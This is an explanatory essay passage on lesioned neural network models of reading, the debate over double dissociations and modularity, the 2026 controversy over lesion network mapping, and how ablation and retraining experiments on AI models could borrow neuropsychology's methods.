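Hinton and Shallice trained the network for about 1,000 passes through the words, until every meaning unit came within 0.1 of its correct value. Then they removed units or connections at random from one place at a time, or added noise to the connections. They counted a response only if the network's output was close to the meaning of some word and clearly closer to that word than to any other. Otherwise, they recorded no response.

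The damaged network sometimes read "cat" as "cot", which looks similar, as "dog", which has a similar meaning, or as "rat", which is similar in both ways. Damage almost anywhere produced all these kinds of error more often than chance. The only exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, which impaired the network least. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meanings relatively more errors of meaning, but even damage entirely inside the clean-up loop caused visual errors. This happens because damage changes where the network settles, so activity that starts near the meaning of "cat" can end at the meaning of "cot" or "dog". A patient who makes both visual errors and errors of meaning may therefore have damage in only one place.

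One of their results suggests caution in inferring a separate module from a single patient's impairment. After they damaged the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units, the network still read 75% of the food words but at most 34% of the words in any other category. A neurologist who saw this pattern in a patient might suspect a separate store of knowledge about food. In the network, the pattern was an accident of one training run. It did not appear in a second copy that had the same design and had learned the same words but had started training from different random connection strengths.

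### A double dissociation without separate modules

Plaut and Shallice then trained a similar network on 20 concrete words and 20 abstract ones, including pairs that look alike, such as "tart" and "tact". They gave the abstract words fewer features of meaning, on the theory that "tact" brings fewer definite properties to mind than "tart". They also added a second network that turned meanings into sounds, so the system's answers were pronunciations.

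They damaged each set of connections 50 times at each of several levels of severity. Three of the results show the pattern:

| Damaged connections | Share removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Meaning units to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Meaning units to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

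Damage to the network's direct path from letters to meaning impaired reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, as in most people with deep dyslexia. Severe damage to its clean-up loop impaired concrete words more, as in a rare patient called CAV. Together, the two kinds of damage produce a double dissociation, even though every word passes through the same units and the network has no separate parts for concrete and abstract words.

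Plaut and Shallice explain the difference between concrete and abstract words by their number of semantic features. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which drive the clean-up units strongly, so the clean-up loop can correct a poor signal from the letters. An abstract word activates few meaning units, so it gets less help from the loop and depends more on the direct path. When the loop is badly damaged, concrete words lose the support they relied on, while the network can still read many abstract words correctly.

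Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examined this result further by comparing many separate lesions of equal size. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either path could produce either pattern, although damage to each path usually produced a particular one. Two patients with the same amount of damage in the same place could therefore form a double dissociation.

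Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had only letter units and meaning units. They trained ten versions of it and made ten copies of each, which gave them 100 simulated patients. They removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units mainly impaired performance on concrete words.

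They counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word, however small the difference. Clinicians would usually want a larger gap before calling a deficit selective. Still, the study shows how searching many patients for a striking pair can mislead researchers. If the difference between two abilities follows a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 patients will lie more than two standard deviations above the average, and another 23 will lie more than two below it. Someone who publishes one patient from each end has a double dissociation, even though all 1,000 came from a single distribution. Juola and Plunkett made this argument with their own network in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000).

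### What the defenders answer

Bullinaria does not think Plaut refuted the link between double dissociation and modules. He and Nick Chater had found that networks that spread their work evenly over all their units produce only single dissociations, in which regular items survive damage better than irregular ones. Earlier reports of double dissociations in such networks came mostly from very small ones, where a single unit could act as a module. He thinks he and Plaut disagree mainly about terminology. The direct path and the clean-up loop in Plaut's network do different jobs, so one could call them modules, even though neither handles only one kind of word. Malharin and colleagues also allow that the layers of Plaut's network might count as modules.

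But Bullinaria accepts one exception, in which a network that spreads its work evenly can lose rare regular words and keep common irregular ones, or do the reverse. This happens because a word's frequency and regularity both affect how well it survives damage. Researchers who compare two kinds of words therefore have to match them for frequency before drawing conclusions about modules.

Davies defends the use of double dissociations more generally. He thinks neuropsychologists have rarely relied on them as proof, although Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof". They look for the best explanation of all the evidence, as other scientists do. Computer models have made this harder by adding new explanations to compare. Davies points out that nobody writes papers complaining that reaction times prove nothing, although no theory follows from them with certainty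 either.

Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) likewise used models of spelling to argue that damage should remain informative about systems with blurred boundaries. Chater is more sceptical of double dissociation as a general principle, but he thinks even a single dissociation can be a problem for a particular theory. For example, WB's inability to read invented words is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

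Conversely, a system can have modules that double dissociations fail to reveal. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system whose parts were known in advance, and concludes that double dissociations typically fail in this way when a system is modular. In a car, for example, one fault may stop the headlights but not the horn, and another the horn but not the headlights. A mechanic could infer from these faults that each has some part the other doesn't need, but would learn nothing about the battery they share.

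Plaut's network undermines the inference that concrete and abstract words depend on separate parts, but not the observation that the network can lose much of one ability and keep more of the other. That observation is often enough for questions about graceful degradation. If some people reason well without much language and others speak well but reason poorly, neither ability completely depends on the other in adults, whether or not each has its own place in the brain.

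### When different disorders produce the same map

Neuroscientists also use scans to get from symptoms to brain networks. With lesion network mapping, a popular method that dates from 2015, they try to explain why damage in quite different places can cause the same symptom. The method is based on the idea that the damaged places all belong to one network. In 2026 neuroscientists began to argue about whether it works.

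The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* uses epilepsy as an example. Researchers look up the site of one patient's lesion in a reference map of the connections in healthy brains to find which other regions normally work with the damaged one. They repeat this for each patient with epilepsy and combine the results into a single map.

A lesion network map combines lesions from patients with connections measured in healthy people. Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *Causal mapping of human brain function* that lesions support conclusions about causes that ordinary brain imaging does not. The connections in the map, however, are correlations.

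van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, found that maps for conditions as different as addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy look very similar. Their mathematical analysis suggested that the method pushes every condition towards almost the same map, because it always draws on the same reference connections.

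This could happen in a toy brain with four regions, A, B, C and D, each connected only to a hub, H. Suppose lesions in A or B cause one disorder, and lesions in C or D cause another. Every lesion is connected to H, so H appears central to each disorder on its map. Yet no patient has damage in H, and the two disorders share no lesion site.

In the search for general intelligence, a set of highly connected regions that appears for every condition could easily be mistaken for a general core that all thinking needs.

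Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method in much of their work, say that they already correct for the problem. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they rely on specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one condition with lesions behind others. In the toy brain, H would drop out of the comparison because it appears in both maps. Siddiqi and Fox reanalysed their data after the critique and concluded that the maps differ between conditions. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can repair a method that draws every network from a single reference map. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the analysis, so other researchers could easily have left the tests out.

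More than 200 papers had used the method by then, and at least seven clinical trials were under way. František Váša, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the critique, told Askham that the truth probably lies between the two positions. He also pointed to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*. They moved each lesion to a random place in the brain, keeping its size and shape, and made a new map from the moved lesions. They did this 10,000 times to learn how strongly each region would appear by chance. A hub then had to appear more often than other regions to count as a finding.

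| Lesions | Number | What remained after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and a relay station for signals from the eyes |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a region deep in the brain |
| Migraine | 11 | Nothing |
| A random mixture of conditions | 100 | Nothing |
| Artificial lesions | 100 | Nothing |

The last two rows are the most reassuring, because a sound method should find nothing there, and the usual version had shown high overlap in both. The results for vision and memory also match what neurologists know from other evidence. Migraine is harder to judge, since 11 lesions may be too few to reveal a real network. The paper had not yet passed peer review. If its results hold up, the method can find real networks, but published maps made without such a control need checking.

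### What carries over to AI

Human patients show that at least one kind of generally intelligent system can survive the loss of a large part. If such a loss always made general intelligence collapse, C1, the girl with no cortex in her left hemisphere, could not think as well as she does.

Even if human intelligence can degrade gracefully, it does not follow that other general intelligences can. The 473 patients in the study by Sozer and colleagues had different injuries, but their brains all followed the same basic design, so studying them can reveal a great deal about that design and little about others. If Richard Loosemore was right that evolution happened to find an unusually forgiving design, human brains would even be a misleading guide to the machines that engineers build.

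People with impairments have also usually had time to compensate, unlike a model with fixed connection strengths. So the existence of blind mathematicians doesn't show that a model will still be able to do mathematics after a developer deletes the parts it uses for images.

The methods of neuropsychology carry over to AI models better than its results do. Like neuropsychologists, researchers who compare ablations have to ask whether one task is simply harder, whether the rest of the model has changed its behaviour, and whether they selected the most striking case. They should also ablate several copies of the model, trained from different random starting points, before they call a group of neurons a module, as the food words in Hinton and Shallice's network show.

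### Experiments that patients cannot provide

AI models allow researchers to avoid most of the problems that make patients hard to interpret:

| Problem with patients | What researchers can do with a model |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the score before the injury | Test the same model before the ablation |
| A stroke damages neighbouring areas together | Remove exactly the chosen units, then restore them and remove the neighbours |
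| Each patient has a different injury | Make the same ablation in many trained copies |
| Few patients have damage to just the two areas of interest | Remove each part alone and then both, as in the pairwise removal test |
| Those with the widest losses drop out of the study | Record every result, including a complete failure |
| Learning before and after the injury is hard to control | Retrain the damaged model, or train a new one without the part |

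Retraining would be the most valuable of these, because it can separate the roles that human evidence tends to mix up. Suppose a model scores 90 on a reasoning test. Researchers remove a part and test the model at once, then let it train further and test it again. They also train a new model that never has the part, on the same data and with the same amount of computing. Three invented outcomes would have quite different meanings:

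| Immediately after removal | After further training | New model without the part | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 85 | 85 | The model relied on the part, but others can replace it |
| 88 | 88 | 45 | The part was needed for learning but not for later use |
| 40 | 45 | 45 | The part was needed for both |

The middle row is what we would expect if people need language to learn arithmetic but not to do it afterwards, just as the wooden frame is needed to build the arch but not to hold it up. The human evidence for this comes from comparing people who differ in many other ways, whereas two models could differ only in when they lost language.

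Training a large model several times costs so much that researchers will mostly have to run such experiments on small ones, which may have fewer backups. An ability such as language also has no clear boundary in a model that learned almost everything from text, so nobody can yet remove it as precisely as the table suggests. And a result from one design would again apply only to that design. But researchers can vary a model's design and repeat the experiment, which nobody can do with a human brain.
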